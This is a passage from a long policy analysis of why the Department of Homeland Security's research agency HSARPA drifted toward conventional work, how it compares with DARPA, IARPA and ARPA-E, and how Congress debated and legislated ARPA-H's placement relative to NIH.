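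O'Toole also argued for leaving early research to others because the directorate wanted to deliver useful technology within two to five years. It therefore looked for ideas that others had already invested in. For airport checkpoints, it adapted tens of millions of dollars' worth of basic science that DARPA and universities had produced for other purposes. A directorate with a modest budget and many urgent duties may well do more good this way than by competing with DARPA.

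The earlier example assumed that users adopt everything that works. Without that assumption, the department's approach can be the better one. Suppose a component has promised to use A if it succeeds, but B has no committed user and only a one in four chance of adoption even if it works. B's expected benefit falls from $100 million to $25 million, below A's $40 million. B is the better choice only if its chance of adoption is above 40 per cent. An agency that ignores adoption can therefore waste money on long shots, though a cautious panel can still miss opportunities.

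This is a good reason to involve users, but not to let them help decide which technical risks to take. A component could agree to test a prototype if one works and leave HSARPA to judge whether the attempt is worthwhile. Cohen's HSARPA came close to this arrangement, since users took part in its prototype demonstrations but had no vote on its projects. It handed over only one technology in two years and did not last long enough to show whether the arrangement would work.

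The directorate's main evidence for its own system is also weaker than it looks. O'Toole reported that the share of projects "deemed likely to transition in the near term" had risen from 25 to 49 per cent. These figures were forecasts, and the directorate could have raised the share without improving any project, by cancelling those unlikely to transition soon. If 25 of 100 projects are likely to reach users soon, cancelling 49 of the others raises the share to 25 of 51, or 49 per cent. The rise probably came from both better planning and cancellations.

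Relying on other people's early research can also leave gaps. DARPA chooses its problems for the armed forces, so there may be no early research on a danger that concerns only civilian security. O'Toole told the Senate that some problems in biosecurity, cybersecurity and disaster response needed sustained public investment "beyond the responsibilities" of the directorate. Yet Congress had created HSARPA, which was part of that directorate, partly to promote revolutionary changes in homeland security technology.

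O'Toole's successor, Reginald Brothers, kept the Apex projects and proposed making them longer, according to Defense Daily's *New DHS S&T Chief Plans To Expand Apex Programs*. Brothers (2016) told Senate appropriators that the directorate had since expanded them, and credited greater flexibility in its budget. The Department of Homeland Security's *HSARPA Program Managers*, a staff list from about the same time, suggests that the agency's work had come to follow the components' daily tasks closely. It names managers for checked baggage, passenger checkpoints, air cargo, shipping containers and border tunnels. A few entries, such as single-cell genomics and computer networks that keep changing to confuse attackers, sound more like DARPA's work, but most look like technical support for the agencies that search bags and patrol borders.

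## How far placement explains HSARPA's decline

Specialists who study copies of DARPA usually say that HSARPA failed because its parent, the Science and Technology Directorate, absorbed it. William Bonvillian, who teaches science and technology policy at MIT, makes this case in *IARPA*, a book chapter on the intelligence agencies' ARPA. He writes that the directorate never let HSARPA become a separate operating unit and placed it within "a more traditional budget and policy office". Much of the early staff, including many people from DARPA, left in frustration.

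Bonvillian had told Congress much the same in April 2007. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), an expert review of the energy agency, quotes his testimony that HSARPA was "closely controlled by a budget and policy bureaucracy" that effectively made all its investment and award decisions. The Congressional Research Service (2009) also relied on this testimony in a briefing on ARPA-E. The verdict is less widely supported than it looks, because much of the evidence for it comes from one witness.

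Bonvillian was largely right about the money, because portfolio managers outside HSARPA held the funds for its projects. But HSARPA itself made the 17 awards for its chemical and biological detection project, so the testimony probably overstated the bureaucracy's control over awards.

Other specialists doubt that DARPA is easy to copy anywhere. Erica Fuchs, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper on when the ARPA model works, argued in *Cloning DARPA Successfully* (2009) that the copies might have taken little from DARPA "besides its initials". She lists HSARPA among the copies but gives no evidence specific to it. She attributes DARPA's success to managers who travel constantly, find scattered researchers with related ideas, fund them and make them share their results, until a new research community forms. An agency could be ideally placed in government and still lack such managers.

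William Schneider, a member of the Pentagon's science advisory board, calls attempts to copy DARPA "unblemished by success" in his foreword to *Visions of ARPA* (2020), a British collection edited by Mansfield and Owen. If copies fail wherever they sit in government, HSARPA's parent may not deserve much of the blame for its decline. But Schneider's only American example is ARPA-E, and he compares it with everything DARPA had achieved since 1958, a standard few research agencies of any kind would meet.

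### Too little money

HSARPA may have been too small, since its budget under Cohen was only about an eightieth of DARPA's. But the earlier HSARPA was much larger. The administration requested $350 million for its Acceleration Fund for fiscal 2004. ARPA-E has run on less, receiving between $180 million and $306 million in each year from fiscal 2011 to 2017, according to the National Academies. The early HSARPA handled sums on that scale, but its director did not control how the money was spent.

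The budget cuts of fiscal 2011 and 2012 did more obvious damage. In 2012 the directorate's appropriation fell to its lowest level since Congress began funding the department. Shea reports that the directorate concentrated on biological defence, unclassified cyber security, explosives detection in aviation and equipment for first responders. It also cancelled multi-year programmes early, probably including some that might have produced results with several more years of funding. Early cancellation is especially harmful to risky research, where a project may show nothing useful until its last year.

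But the cuts came too late to explain HSARPA's change of purpose. Bolka had described its work as mostly conventional in January 2004, and O'Toole moved the directorate's ordinary research into it in August 2010, before fiscal 2011 began. When funding recovered in fiscal 2013, the directorate restarted some paused programmes and widened its range of subjects, but Shea found in September 2013 that HSARPA's work was still mostly conventional.

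HSARPA's research also shared a budget with the directorate's buildings. For fiscal 2014 the directorate requested $1,397 million, including $714 million to build one animal disease laboratory. O'Toole had told House appropriators in 2012 that agency leaders often had to choose between promising research and needed repairs or construction. Congress could still take money from an ARPA with its own appropriation to pay for a laboratory, but it would have to do so openly.

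The directorate also could not start new programmes while it was on a stopgap budget. When Congress has not agreed a budget by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies for a time at roughly their previous level. This harms an ARPA more than most agencies, because an ARPA is always ending projects and starting others. A programme manager on a three-year term who waits six months to begin loses a sixth of that term. Since fiscal 2010, Congress had let the directorate keep its research money for three years, which helped a little. But the Defense Department also works under continuing resolutions, so they cannot explain why DARPA kept its character and HSARPA did not.

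### Leaders, Congress and the law

HSARPA had no director for about its first year, while the rest of the directorate was dividing up the work. Each of the three under secretaries the Senate confirmed between 2003 and 2009 then reorganised the directorate. HSARPA became first a general office for outside research, then a small fund for risky projects, and finally a large office managing conventional research.

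HSARPA's legal position was the same under all three under secretaries, and it let each of them remake the agency, though it did not determine what each would want. Cohen showed that an under secretary who wanted a small DARPA could have one. But his version of the agency ended nine months after O'Toole took office. The director had no separate budget and no guaranteed share of the research with which to resist her.

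Congress also wanted quick results. In 2011 the House Appropriations Committee wrote that the directorate "should prioritize the development of near-term, operational projects". House and Senate negotiators then gave the directorate a single large research account and let it move money within that account without formal permission, but told it to concentrate on work that promised tangible contributions "in the near term". An HSARPA outside the directorate would have faced the same committees. DARPA has had an easier time with Congress, with relatively simple oversight and general support from key members and their staff, according to *Energy Research and the "DARPA Model"* (Van Atta, 2007), testimony by a researcher who had studied the agency for years.

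The Homeland Security Act itself is the rival explanation hardest to dismiss, because it required HSARPA to deploy technology as well as revolutionise it. Physics Today's *DHS Research Director* (2003) reported that when the department named Bolka as director, it said the job would involve "accelerating the prototyping and deployment of technologies that reduce homeland vulnerabilities". This is almost word for word the third purpose of the Acceleration Fund, so the department could turn HSARPA towards immediate needs without distorting the law.

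Bonvillian similarly warned, in a 2007 article that the Congressional Research Service summarises, that an agency asked to pursue both breakthroughs and incremental improvements may spend money meant for breakthroughs on the incremental work.

This mixed mission would have weakened HSARPA under any parent. If it had answered directly to the Secretary and had its own $350 million, its director would still have received urgent requests from the border and airport agencies and been legally required to help with some of them. But the director could have decided to spend, say, half the money on revolutionary research and defended that choice to Congress. In reality, that decision belonged to the Under Secretary.

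### DARPA's place in the Defense Department

DARPA is the best test of the common verdict because it also sits in a security department, one with wars to fight and weapons to maintain. It has survived there for decades, so such departments do not inevitably absorb their ARPAs.

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, reported to the Secretary of Defense through the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. HSARPA's director also had one senior research official between him and the Secretary of Homeland Security, so the number of levels cannot explain much of HSARPA's decline. Rank may explain a little more, since Van Atta describes the defence research director of the time as the third-highest official in the Department of Defense.

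A larger difference was that ARPA did not have to meet the stated requirements of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which had their own research organisations for that. ARPA had no laboratories, stood apart from the services and looked for capabilities they had not asked for. Its parent still had influence. From the 1960s to the 1980s, officials in the Secretary's office described the military problems they considered most important, and ARPA proposed technologies that might solve them, but ARPA's director was responsible for the research.

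The homeland security department instead moved research from its operating components into the directorate. It transferred the customs service's research in fiscal 2005 and the Transportation Security Administration's, including its laboratory, in fiscal 2006. The Coast Guard kept its own programme only because Congress rejected the department's plans to move it. Components that had lost their researchers had good reason to treat the directorate as their research office. The Government Accountability Office later found research or related work in 12 other parts of the department, so the components had not lost all of it. Bolka had already estimated, before the transfers, that only a tenth of HSARPA's work resembled DARPA's, so the transfers strengthened an existing tendency.

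Stealth aircraft show how much this separation can matter. DARPA wanted to build a combat aircraft that radar could hardly detect. The Air Force had little interest in a slow plane that manoeuvred poorly and could fly only at night. DARPA went ahead with a test aircraft called Have Blue, which gave the Defense Department's leaders enough confidence to fund a full programme. They limited the resulting plane, the F-117A, to a few important missions that existing aircraft could not perform well, and worked with Congress to protect its budget.

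Under the portfolio review that O'Toole introduced at the homeland security directorate, the equivalent of the Air Force would have helped score a project like the stealth plane every year. The project might have survived, since its potential impact was enormous, but its supporters would have needed good marks from an organisation that did not want the plane.

DARPA's distance from users has sometimes delayed the adoption of its technology. Its managers once decided that they had shown what unmanned aircraft could do and that others should pay for further development. The aircraft then took more than a decade to reach service, even with special attention from the Secretary of Defense's office. Homeland security components complained about unused prototypes, a problem that DARPA has too.

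DARPA's parent department has not always protected the agency's long-range work either. In the 1960s, at the request of the Secretary of Defense, the defence research director John Foster had ARPA run applied research for the war in Vietnam. Foster also made ARPA hand its mature missile defence programme to the Army, which upset some ARPA managers. But Bonvillian and Van Atta, in *ARPA-E and DARPA*, see that transfer as an early attempt to confirm that ARPA should develop technology and leave others to implement it. O'Toole, by contrast, gave HSARPA most of her directorate's ordinary research.

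HSARPA also differed from DARPA in having no dedicated funding, which the Congressional Research Service suggests may have limited its autonomy. DARPA has its own very large budget, so it can take on an urgent wartime task without giving up all its other work. It also began with President Eisenhower's personal support and three problems he considered urgent: space, missile defence and the detection of nuclear tests. DARPA's history shows that a security department can protect an ARPA for decades, but not which of these advantages mattered most, because DARPA had them all at once.

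ARPA-E helps to separate some of these factors because it has a modest budget but strong legal protection. The National Academies' 2005 proposal would have placed it under an under secretary, like HSARPA. Congress instead had ARPA-E's director report to the Secretary of Energy and required a budget separate from the rest of the department's. It also barred any other programme from reporting to the director. A similar rule would have made it much harder for O'Toole to move six divisions into HSARPA. Members of Congress knew about HSARPA's troubles, and they discussed the agency at a House hearing in April 2007 just before turning to ARPA-E's reporting structure.

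But ARPA-E had another advantage besides its protections. The Energy Department has no equivalent of the armed services waiting to use its results, and no airport screeners or border guards with urgent requests. An earlier energy programme suggests that this advantage is not enough on its own. From 1977 to 2000 the department ran a small division for risky research, which had $10–11 million a year in the mid-1990s. It was deeply embedded in the department and followed its ordinary hiring rules. In the late 1990s the department cut the division's budget, cancelled several of its projects and barred it from starting new ones.

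### IARPA and its users

IARPA's users have needs at least as urgent as those of the homeland security components. The Director of National Intelligence created IARPA in 2007 to serve 16 intelligence organisations, but placed it in the office that oversees them. By design, IARPA has no operational mission. According to the Congressional Research Service, IARPA says it works on what its users "might want in the future, not on the requirements they have today". Lisa Porter, its first director and a former DARPA programme manager, ruled out "quick wins" and "low hanging fruit", which officials had wanted from HSARPA in its first years.

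IARPA involves its users, the intelligence agencies, when a manager pitches a programme, when it assesses proposals and when it reviews each programme every six months. But the programme managers lead the assessment of proposals and decide the direction of the work, and the director and deputy director approve new programmes. The agencies can warn that a technology will be impractical but cannot insist on a safer one.

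This arrangement seems to work fairly well. Bonvillian reports the IARPA director's figure that 70 per cent of programmes beyond their midpoint had transferred at least one technology to an intelligence agency. A minor tool counts as much as a major breakthrough in that figure, so it is a weak measure of the research's value. But it is some evidence that agencies will adopt results from projects they did not choose. IARPA also spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing and has a full-time official who works on transferring technology to users, which both help persuade cautious agencies to adopt its results.

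Being part of a security organisation can still slow IARPA down. Its programme managers need a high-level security clearance before they start, which takes several months and sometimes more than a year. DARPA and ARPA-E pride themselves on hiring much faster.

HSARPA's decline is hard to blame simply on its belonging to a security department, because DARPA and IARPA also sit in security organizations. Its position within the department is a better explanation. HSARPA had no money of its own, and its parent needed it to do the ordinary research that, in defense, the armed services do for themselves. Cohen's years show that this position did not force HSARPA to be cautious. But it left the agency unable to resist when under secretaries, appropriators and users asked for conventional work, which the law gave them good grounds to do.

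### What became of HSARPA

Bonvillian credits O'Toole with trying to re-establish HSARPA between 2009 and 2013, while Shea finds that it returned to conventional research in those years. They may both be right. O'Toole gave HSARPA the divisions and staff of a substantial operating unit, which Bonvillian thought it had lacked, but she did not give it DARPA's appetite for risk.

HSARPA was still a working unit in November 2016. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a web page archived that month, lists Patrick Carrick as director. On the page, the department promises research that will produce "revolutionary changes" and "front-line products" for its components.

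The first Trump administration then moved away from HSARPA, according to Bonvillian, who does not explain what it changed. The 2020 edition of the U.S. Code still establishes the agency and has its director report to the Under Secretary. HSARPA certainly outlasted O'Toole, but the statute is weak evidence that a working agency survived, because it would read the same if HSARPA had no staff.

The directorate that houses HSARPA is shrinking. Congress gave it $831 million for fiscal 2026, and the administration requested $754 million for 2027, about 9 per cent less. The request would reportedly cut its positions from 573 to 408. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) puts the whole department's request for research and development at $375 million, only 0.38 per cent of its discretionary budget. DARPA requested more than 13 times as much for the same year.

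Late budgets also remain a problem. The department operated under a continuing resolution for all of fiscal 2025, and Congress did not pass the department's 2026 appropriations until the end of April, almost seven months into the fiscal year.

The directorate has been gaining research that Congress once kept away from it. In 2005 a presidential directive created a separate office for nuclear detection, directly under the Secretary, which took over the directorate's work on nuclear and radiological threats. The Obama administration twice proposed moving the office's more ambitious research back to the directorate, and Congress refused both times. In 2011 House appropriators explained that the research might lose support there because of the directorate's shift to "quicker payoff investments". In the same report, they urged the directorate to favour near-term projects. The nuclear office later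 became part of a larger one for countering weapons of mass destruction. The second Trump administration has been dismantling that larger office and moving research from it into the directorate.

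## The dispute over putting ARPA-H inside NIH

Congress created HSARPA and its parent directorate together in 2002, but the Biden administration proposed putting ARPA-H inside an existing research institution, NIH. According to Report on Research Compliance (2022), the president first proposed this in a memorandum to Congress on 9 April 2021. The full budget request asked for $6.5 billion over three years. Michael Stebbins, a geneticist, and Geoffrey Ling, a former army doctor who had led DARPA's biotechnology office, had already outlined such an agency in a white paper, and both opposed placing it in NIH. Congress did not settle the matter until December 2022.

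### Becerra's choice

In July 2021 the House voted to give ARPA-H $3 billion in an NIH account, but only if Congress also passed a law establishing the agency. The spending law that President Biden signed on 15 March 2022 dropped that condition. It put $1 billion in a new HHS account and let the department's secretary, Xavier Becerra, decide where to put the agency.

The Congressional Research Service reports that the law gave Becerra 30 days to move the agency to any part of HHS, including NIH, but required him to notify Congress at least 15 days beforehand. He therefore had to decide by 30 March. Good Science Project's *Why ARPA-H Should Be Independent* (2022) called it odd that Congress had left the decision to one person without giving any criteria. Tom Cole, the senior Republican on the House subcommittee that funds HHS, later said that appropriators had left basic questions about the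 agency's structure open because other committees were responsible for them.

Members of Congress then lobbied Becerra themselves. STAT News' *Lawmakers and a Pelosi aide turn lobbyist to push for new health* describes a meeting on 25 March with Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, and Anna Eshoo, who chaired the House health subcommittee. Regina Dugan, a former director of DARPA, and an aide to Speaker Nancy Pelosi joined them. They wanted the agency to be separate from NIH, while Francis Collins, who had recently retired as NIH's director and was advising the White House on science, wanted it inside. STAT doubted the choice was really Becerra's, since cabinet secretaries rarely defy the president.

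On 30 March Becerra told the appropriations committees that ARPA-H would be part of NIH but that its director would report to him. The next day he told a House subcommittee that the agency would use NIH's administrative services but have its offices away from the NIH campus, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' summary, *HHS Secretary Outlines ARPA-H Plan, Other Budget Priorities at House Hearing*. DeLauro, who chaired the hearing, called the placement a mistake. Becerra's formal notice, published in April, added that "NIH may not subject ARPA-H to NIH policies."

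### The case for NIH

The administration had made its scientific case the previous summer in *A DARPA-like culture at NIH can drive biomedical and health advances* (Lander, Collins and colleagues, 2021), which gave two reasons for choosing NIH. Eric Lander was then the president's science adviser, and Collins and another co-author, Lawrence Tabak, were NIH's two most senior officials, so the proposal to give NIH a new agency came partly from its own leaders.

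Their first reason was that ARPA-H's goals fell within NIH's mission of seeking knowledge about living systems and using it to improve health. This is true but proves little, because that mission could cover almost any medical research. HHS already developed treatments and vaccines for public health emergencies outside NIH, through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA).

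The second reason was that ARPA-H would need NIH's expertise, and that putting it inside NIH would avoid duplicating scientific and administrative work. ARPA-H would work on living things, which scientists understand much less well than the engineered systems DARPA usually works on. A programme manager designing a cancer vaccine might therefore need more help from specialists than one designing an aircraft. But a separate agency could also consult NIH, and the House bill would have required its director to coordinate with the director of NIH.

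Lander and colleagues also argued that NIH had run ambitious, closely managed programmes before. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 without the technology it needed and finished ahead of schedule. During the COVID-19 pandemic, NIH's RADx programme supported 32 new testing technologies, which together provided two million tests a day by mid-2021. These examples show that NIH could work this way when its leaders wanted it to. But Lander and colleagues acknowledged that the programmes had needed "bespoke solutions and herculean efforts" to get started, and warned that ARPA-H must not become a typical NIH institute.

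Esther Krofah of the Milken Institute, a think tank, told a House hearing in February 2022 that ARPA-H could succeed inside NIH and would benefit from easy access to NIH's staff and facilities. The Sociable's *Congress hears testimony on whether ARPA-H should be independent agency or part* (2022) reports that she cited ARPA-E, which had developed its own culture within the Department of Energy. But ARPA-E's director reports to the Secretary of Energy, so ARPA-E is a better precedent for a separate agency within HHS than for one inside NIH.

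Sudip Parikh, who heads the American Association for the Advancement of Science, made a more practical argument for NIH. He called it "the worst possible place to put ARPA-H except for everywhere else" in government. He told STAT that HHS itself lacked the infrastructure to start hiring people and signing contracts immediately. Without NIH's infrastructure, he expected the first contract to take a year and a half to two years.

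The $1 billion was available only until 30 September 2024, so if ARPA-H had started in April 2022 and taken 18 to 24 months to sign its first contract, it would have had only six to twelve months left to commit the money. Parikh did not explain how he reached his estimate, and BARDA's work with industry suggests that HHS had some relevant experience outside NIH. But a long delay is plausible, because HSARPA relied on other offices for contracts and recruitment in its early years.

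### The case for a separate agency

Keith Yamamoto, a vice chancellor at the University of California, San Francisco, told the February hearing that NIH was "a masterful agency at discovery of new knowledge" but could not turn that knowledge into applications. An agency built to produce applications would need different practices, and Yamamoto thought establishing them inside NIH would be "challenging at best".

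Yamamoto's written testimony also quoted Dugan, who argued that an agency meant to question accepted ideas should not sit inside "the very organization that holds the conventional wisdom". This is a stronger argument than the complaint that NIH is cautious, because even an adventurous research institution has favourite theories, and its leaders may sincerely see a project that contradicts those theories as a waste of money.

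DARPA complicates the argument because it is part of the Defense Department, where the military's conventional wisdom prevails. Ling answered that DARPA had succeeded because it was separate from the department's other research organisations. By that reasoning, ARPA-H could safely belong to HHS but not to NIH.

Yamamoto also warned that it would be hard to recruit a good director if that person had to report to the head of NIH. STAT published this objection the day before Becerra decided that the director would report to the Secretary, which largely removed the problem.

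Eshoo, who wrote the House bill, saw a gap between the risks NIH would take and the returns private investors required. She thought ARPA-H had to be independent to fill it. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Advanced Research Projects Agency-Health Act* (2022), she called autonomy one of DARPA's chief assets.

Many scientists with experience of the ARPAs publicly supported a separate agency, and STAT found none who argued for putting it inside NIH. Their agreement deserves some weight, since they knew how such agencies worked. But most of the prominent ones had worked at DARPA, and people who have succeeded in one organisation may overrate how much its particular arrangements matter.

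Some members of Congress who supported the House bill wanted a separate agency for reasons other than Yamamoto's argument about culture. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the senior Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, criticised NIH for a lack of transparency about the research it funded and the origins of COVID-19. Cole wanted to protect NIH's existing work from having to compete with ARPA-H for money. For fiscal 2023 the administration had requested $4 billion more for ARPA-H but only about $275 million more for the rest of NIH, an increase of 0.6 per cent. Separation would not have ended that competition, because the same subcommittee funded both agencies.

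### Why committees favour safer work

The argument about culture rests partly on peer review, which NIH uses to award most of its grants. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by The Sociable, it can take 18 months or more for an idea to go through a funding announcement and two levels of scientific review before work starts.

A committee can be more conservative than any of its members. Suppose five reviewers judge proposals independently and decide by majority vote. Each has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a conventional proposal and a 30 per cent chance of supporting an unusual one. The panel will then approve the conventional proposal about 84 per cent of the time and the unusual one about 16 per cent. A single programme manager with the same tastes would approve the unusual one 30 per cent of the time, almost twice as often as the panel.

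Real panels discuss and score proposals in more complicated ways, but requiring broad agreement has a similar effect. Applicants who know this may not submit their strangest ideas. The requirement also protects public money when most reviewers dislike a proposal because it is bad.

Relying on investigators to propose the work creates another bias. A laboratory will usually propose something it can do itself, so a project that needs a university, two companies and a hospital network may have no obvious applicant. Lander and colleagues listed complex coordination among the reasons good ideas went unfunded, along with high cost, long timescales and work that was too applied for universities.

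The evidence for this account is suggestive. The Congressional Research Service cites several economic analyses as "some evidence" that NIH underinvests in high-risk research. But it says the same about the pharmaceutical industry, which does not choose its projects through NIH's review panels, so peer review cannot be the only cause of caution in medical research. Evidence that NIH funds too little risky work also does not show that an ARPA would choose risky work well.

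If NIH's peer review was the main problem, the remedy was to exempt ARPA-H from it. The March 2022 spending law had already done that before Becerra decided where to put the agency. Opponents of placing ARPA-H inside NIH therefore also had to show that NIH's habits would spread to it even without NIH's rules.

### How a culture might spread

The Good Science Project thought they would, warning that ARPA-H might slowly adopt NIH's usual practices regardless of the law. It compared the agency to the Office of Financial Research, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that other agencies had missed. The economist Simon Johnson argued that Timothy Geithner, the Treasury Secretary, had opposed creating the office, then took it into the Treasury and made sure it would never be very effective. But Johnson was describing sabotage by a hostile leader, whereas NIH's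 leaders had asked for ARPA-H.

The House and Senate bills were based on different assumptions about how the agency could keep its own culture. Senators Patty Murray and Richard Burr introduced the Senate bill on 10 March 2022, and their committee approved it five days later as part of a larger bill on pandemics. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved Eshoo's bill 55 to 3 in May, and the House passed it on 22 June.

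| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal home | A separate agency within HHS | Part of NIH |
| Director reports to | Secretary of HHS | Director of NIH |
| Director's term | Five years, renewable once | Four years, renewable once |
| Location | Not on an NIH campus | Not on the NIH campus or near Washington |
| Hiring from NIH | Allowed | No one who had worked there in the previous three years |
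| Budget request | Separate | Separate |

The Senate bill relied heavily on rules about where ARPA-H would be located and whom it could hire. Distance from NIH might help a new agency form its own habits, because its managers would not be surrounded by people who work differently. A ban on hiring recent NIH employees has a similar purpose. But neither rule would prevent NIH's director from rejecting a programme.

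These safeguards would also have weakened the case for choosing NIH, by removing much of the benefit of belonging to it. Lander and colleagues wanted ARPA-H to draw on NIH's expertise, but the Senate bill would have kept its offices far from NIH's scientists and stopped it from hiring those who had recently worked there. ARPA-H's director would still have reported to the NIH director.

Many of HSARPA's early recruits from DARPA left, which suggests that staff cannot preserve a culture by themselves. Successive under secretaries had a more visible effect, remaking the agency under the same statute. This supports the House's decision to take ARPA-H's director out of NIH's chain of command, but it also means that a future health secretary could remake ARPA-H in the same way.

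The House bill gave the director some protection from the Secretary too. It would have let ARPA-H officials send Congress testimony and comments on legislation without prior approval, if they made clear the views were their own. A director whose programmes were under threat could then have told Congress directly. The White House supported the bill overall but objected to this provision because it wanted the agency's communications to reflect the views of the executive branch, according to Government Executive's *Defying Biden, Congress Moves to Give the New Health Research Agency More*.

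Rules are easier to enforce than a culture. If NIH tries to impose peer review on an exempt agency, the agency's director can point to the exemption. Becerra's notice went further by exempting ARPA-H from all NIH policies, but a later secretary may be able to change a notice, so it is weaker protection than a statute.

### Borrowing services without accepting control

Becerra told Congress that ARPA-H could "break away from the tethers of governance" at NIH while using its payroll, accounting and human resources services. This independence is easiest to keep when the shared services are routine, because an office such as payroll has little influence over research as long as it pays people correctly.

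Hiring and contracting involve more judgement, so a service provider that handles them can slow an agency down without any formal authority over its research. Suppose a programme manager wants to pay a small company when its device passes a test, and to end the agreement if it fails. A contracting officer used to ordinary grants might ask for extra reviews or put the agreement behind more familiar work. The company might give up waiting, even though nobody at NIH had rejected the project.

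Parikh's argument shows that ARPA-H needed NIH's services at the start, but not that it had to be part of NIH to get them. HSARPA used an Army contracting office without belonging to the Army. An outside agency might have to wait longer for help than one of NIH's own units, but a written agreement with deadlines could reduce that risk.

ARPA-H could also have used NIH's administrative services at first and built its own later. Eshoo's bill would have let the director hire specialists in contracts, finance and information technology, and gave HHS 180 days to transfer the agency out of NIH. The White House objected to the move, arguing that using NIH's existing infrastructure was the most efficient way to administer the agency. If Parikh's estimate was roughly right, 180 days was probably too short to replace that infrastructure. A two-year transition would have met his concern more fully.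 It would still have given Stebbins the separate agency he wanted, and he told STAT he was "looking at the long game".

### Would ARPA-H duplicate existing work?

Some critics thought ARPA-H would waste money whether or not it was part of NIH. McCarty (2022), in *Witnesses argue for ARPA-H as independent agency, but duplication a nagging concern*, reported that several members of Congress and one witness at the February hearing expected it to duplicate existing spending without a matching increase in productive research.

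McMorris Rodgers named several existing NIH efforts, including the Common Fund, which supports research across the agency's institutes, and the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), which works to turn discoveries into treatments. NCATS had faced many of the same questions when Congress created it a decade earlier, according to Citeline's *ARPA-H*. Brian Miller, a physician at Johns Hopkins University, proposed converting part of NIH's $31 billion programme of outside grants into ARPA-H.

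Lander and colleagues replied that almost 90 per cent of NCATS's resources went to a network of clinical research centres and a drug screening hub, and that the Common Fund explored new areas of basic science. They accepted that one modest NCATS programme, the Cures Acceleration Network, had similar aims to ARPA-H. The Congressional Research Service noted that some observers thought NCATS had never received enough money to meet its goals, so Congress might have achieved something similar by giving existing programmes more money.

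NIH and ARPA-H can fund work on the same subject without duplicating each other's efforts. For example, NIH might fund twenty laboratories to study how tumours avoid the immune system while ARPA-H pays three companies to build rival versions of a cancer vaccine. It would be wasteful for ARPA-H to pay for a project that NIH or a company was about to fund anyway.

Placing the agency in NIH would not have guaranteed better coordination. All the programmes on McMorris Rodgers's list had links to NIH, yet she still worried about duplication. Both bills would have set up a committee of officials from several agencies to look for overlaps. The House bill would also have required an independent review of HHS's research every three years.

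The Senate bill would have required applicants to show that they had tried and failed to get private funding. The rule could have kept public money out of projects that investors would support, but it would also have made researchers with risky ideas spend time on pitches they expected to fail.

McMorris Rodgers eventually supported the House bill after negotiating tighter limits. The bill capped administrative costs at 15 per cent of the agency's funding and allowed six offices instead of the 14 the administration had planned. These limits could reduce bureaucracy, but they would not stop two agencies from funding the same research.

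### A missing precedent and a compromise

No speaker mentioned HSARPA in the House's general debate on 22 June, though it was an obvious precedent. It is also absent from the article by Lander and colleagues and from the White House's *Advanced Research Project Agency for Health (ARPA-H)* (2021), the concept paper that Lander and Collins wrote. Lander and Collins used DARPA as their model, Krofah cited ARPA-E, and the Good Science Project used the Treasury as a warning.

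HSARPA would have helped opponents of putting ARPA-H inside NIH, since it showed how a larger research organisation could absorb an ARPA. But it would also have complicated their argument about culture, because HSARPA's parent was a new directorate with no long tradition of peer-reviewed grants to protect, and it controlled the agency through its funding and reporting line.

The House and Senate were still divided in July 2022, when House appropriators proposed $2.75 billion for ARPA-H in an account under the Secretary and the draft Senate bill included $1 billion in an account under NIH. In December, Congress put Becerra's arrangement of nine months earlier into law, passing the authorising act as part of a large spending bill. The act made ARPA-H part of NIH, as the Senate bill had proposed, but had its director report to the Secretary, as in the House bill.

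## What ARPA-H's law protects it from, and what has happened since

ARPA-H's founding law is Section 499A of the Public Health Service Act, which Congress added in December 2022. It is far more detailed than HSARPA's, and most of its safeguards are meant to keep NIH from absorbing the new agency. NIH has not absorbed it, but since February 2025 ARPA-H has come under pressure from the White House and the health secretary, and the law does much less to restrain them.

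### Whom the safeguards restrain

The table sorts the main safeguards by the control they affect. Their full text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

| Control | Provision | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The director reports to the Secretary of HHS | NIH's director |
| Reporting line | The President appoints the director for four years, renewable once | No one, since the section does not limit removal |
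| Research agenda | Awards need no peer review or advisory council approval | NIH |
| Research agenda | The director approves and ends projects, and other agencies may only advise | NIH and other research agencies |
| Staff and services | The director hires and dismisses scientists outside civil service rules | Personnel offices at NIH and HHS |
| Staff and services | No one who worked for NIH in the previous three years may join, with exceptions | ARPA-H's own director |
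| Staff and services | ARPA-H may not have offices on existing NIH campuses | ARPA-H and the Secretary |
| Budget | Any request must propose an appropriation separate from NIH's | The White House, HHS and NIH |
| Publication | The director may send testimony to Congress without clearance | The whole executive branch |

The reporting line does the most to protect ARPA-H from NIH. NIH's director has no authority to approve, delay or cancel an ARPA-H programme, only a seat on an advisory committee with DARPA, the Food and Drug Administration and five other bodies.

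ARPA-H's exemption from peer review is more secure than its exemption from NIH's other rules. Congress wrote the peer review exemption into the act, so a later secretary cannot restore the legal requirement. It left the other exemptions to the Secretary, who "may exempt" ARPA-H from NIH policies in force the day before the act became law. The Secretary had 90 days to publish a list with reasons. Becerra's notice of April 2022 had exempted the agency from all NIH policies, but the new power does not clearly cover policies that NIH adopted after the act. In May 2023 the Congressional Research Service was still asking how much control NIH's director might keep over the agency's operations.

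The campus ban and the three-year bar on NIH staff restrain ARPA-H more than they restrain NIH. The bar excludes many of the people who know publicly funded medical research best, while NIH loses nothing by it. The director may make exceptions for people who are "uniquely qualified", and the bar did not apply to staff who had joined before the act passed.

The director's powers over hiring and contracts probably matter more from day to day. ARPA-H's special hiring powers belong to its director, whereas HSARPA's belonged to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The director can pay scientists up to $400,000, the President's salary. When a project needs a flexible agreement, its programme manager explains why in writing to the director, who decides. The act does not require a signature from NIH or the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

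Congress included the clause on testimony although the White House had objected to a similar one in the House bill. The director can criticize a proposed law to Congress without showing the statement to anyone first, as long as it makes clear that the views are the director's own. But the clause covers only legislation, and the agency's budget request is still part of the President's, so a director who wanted $1.5 billion may have to ask for $945 million.

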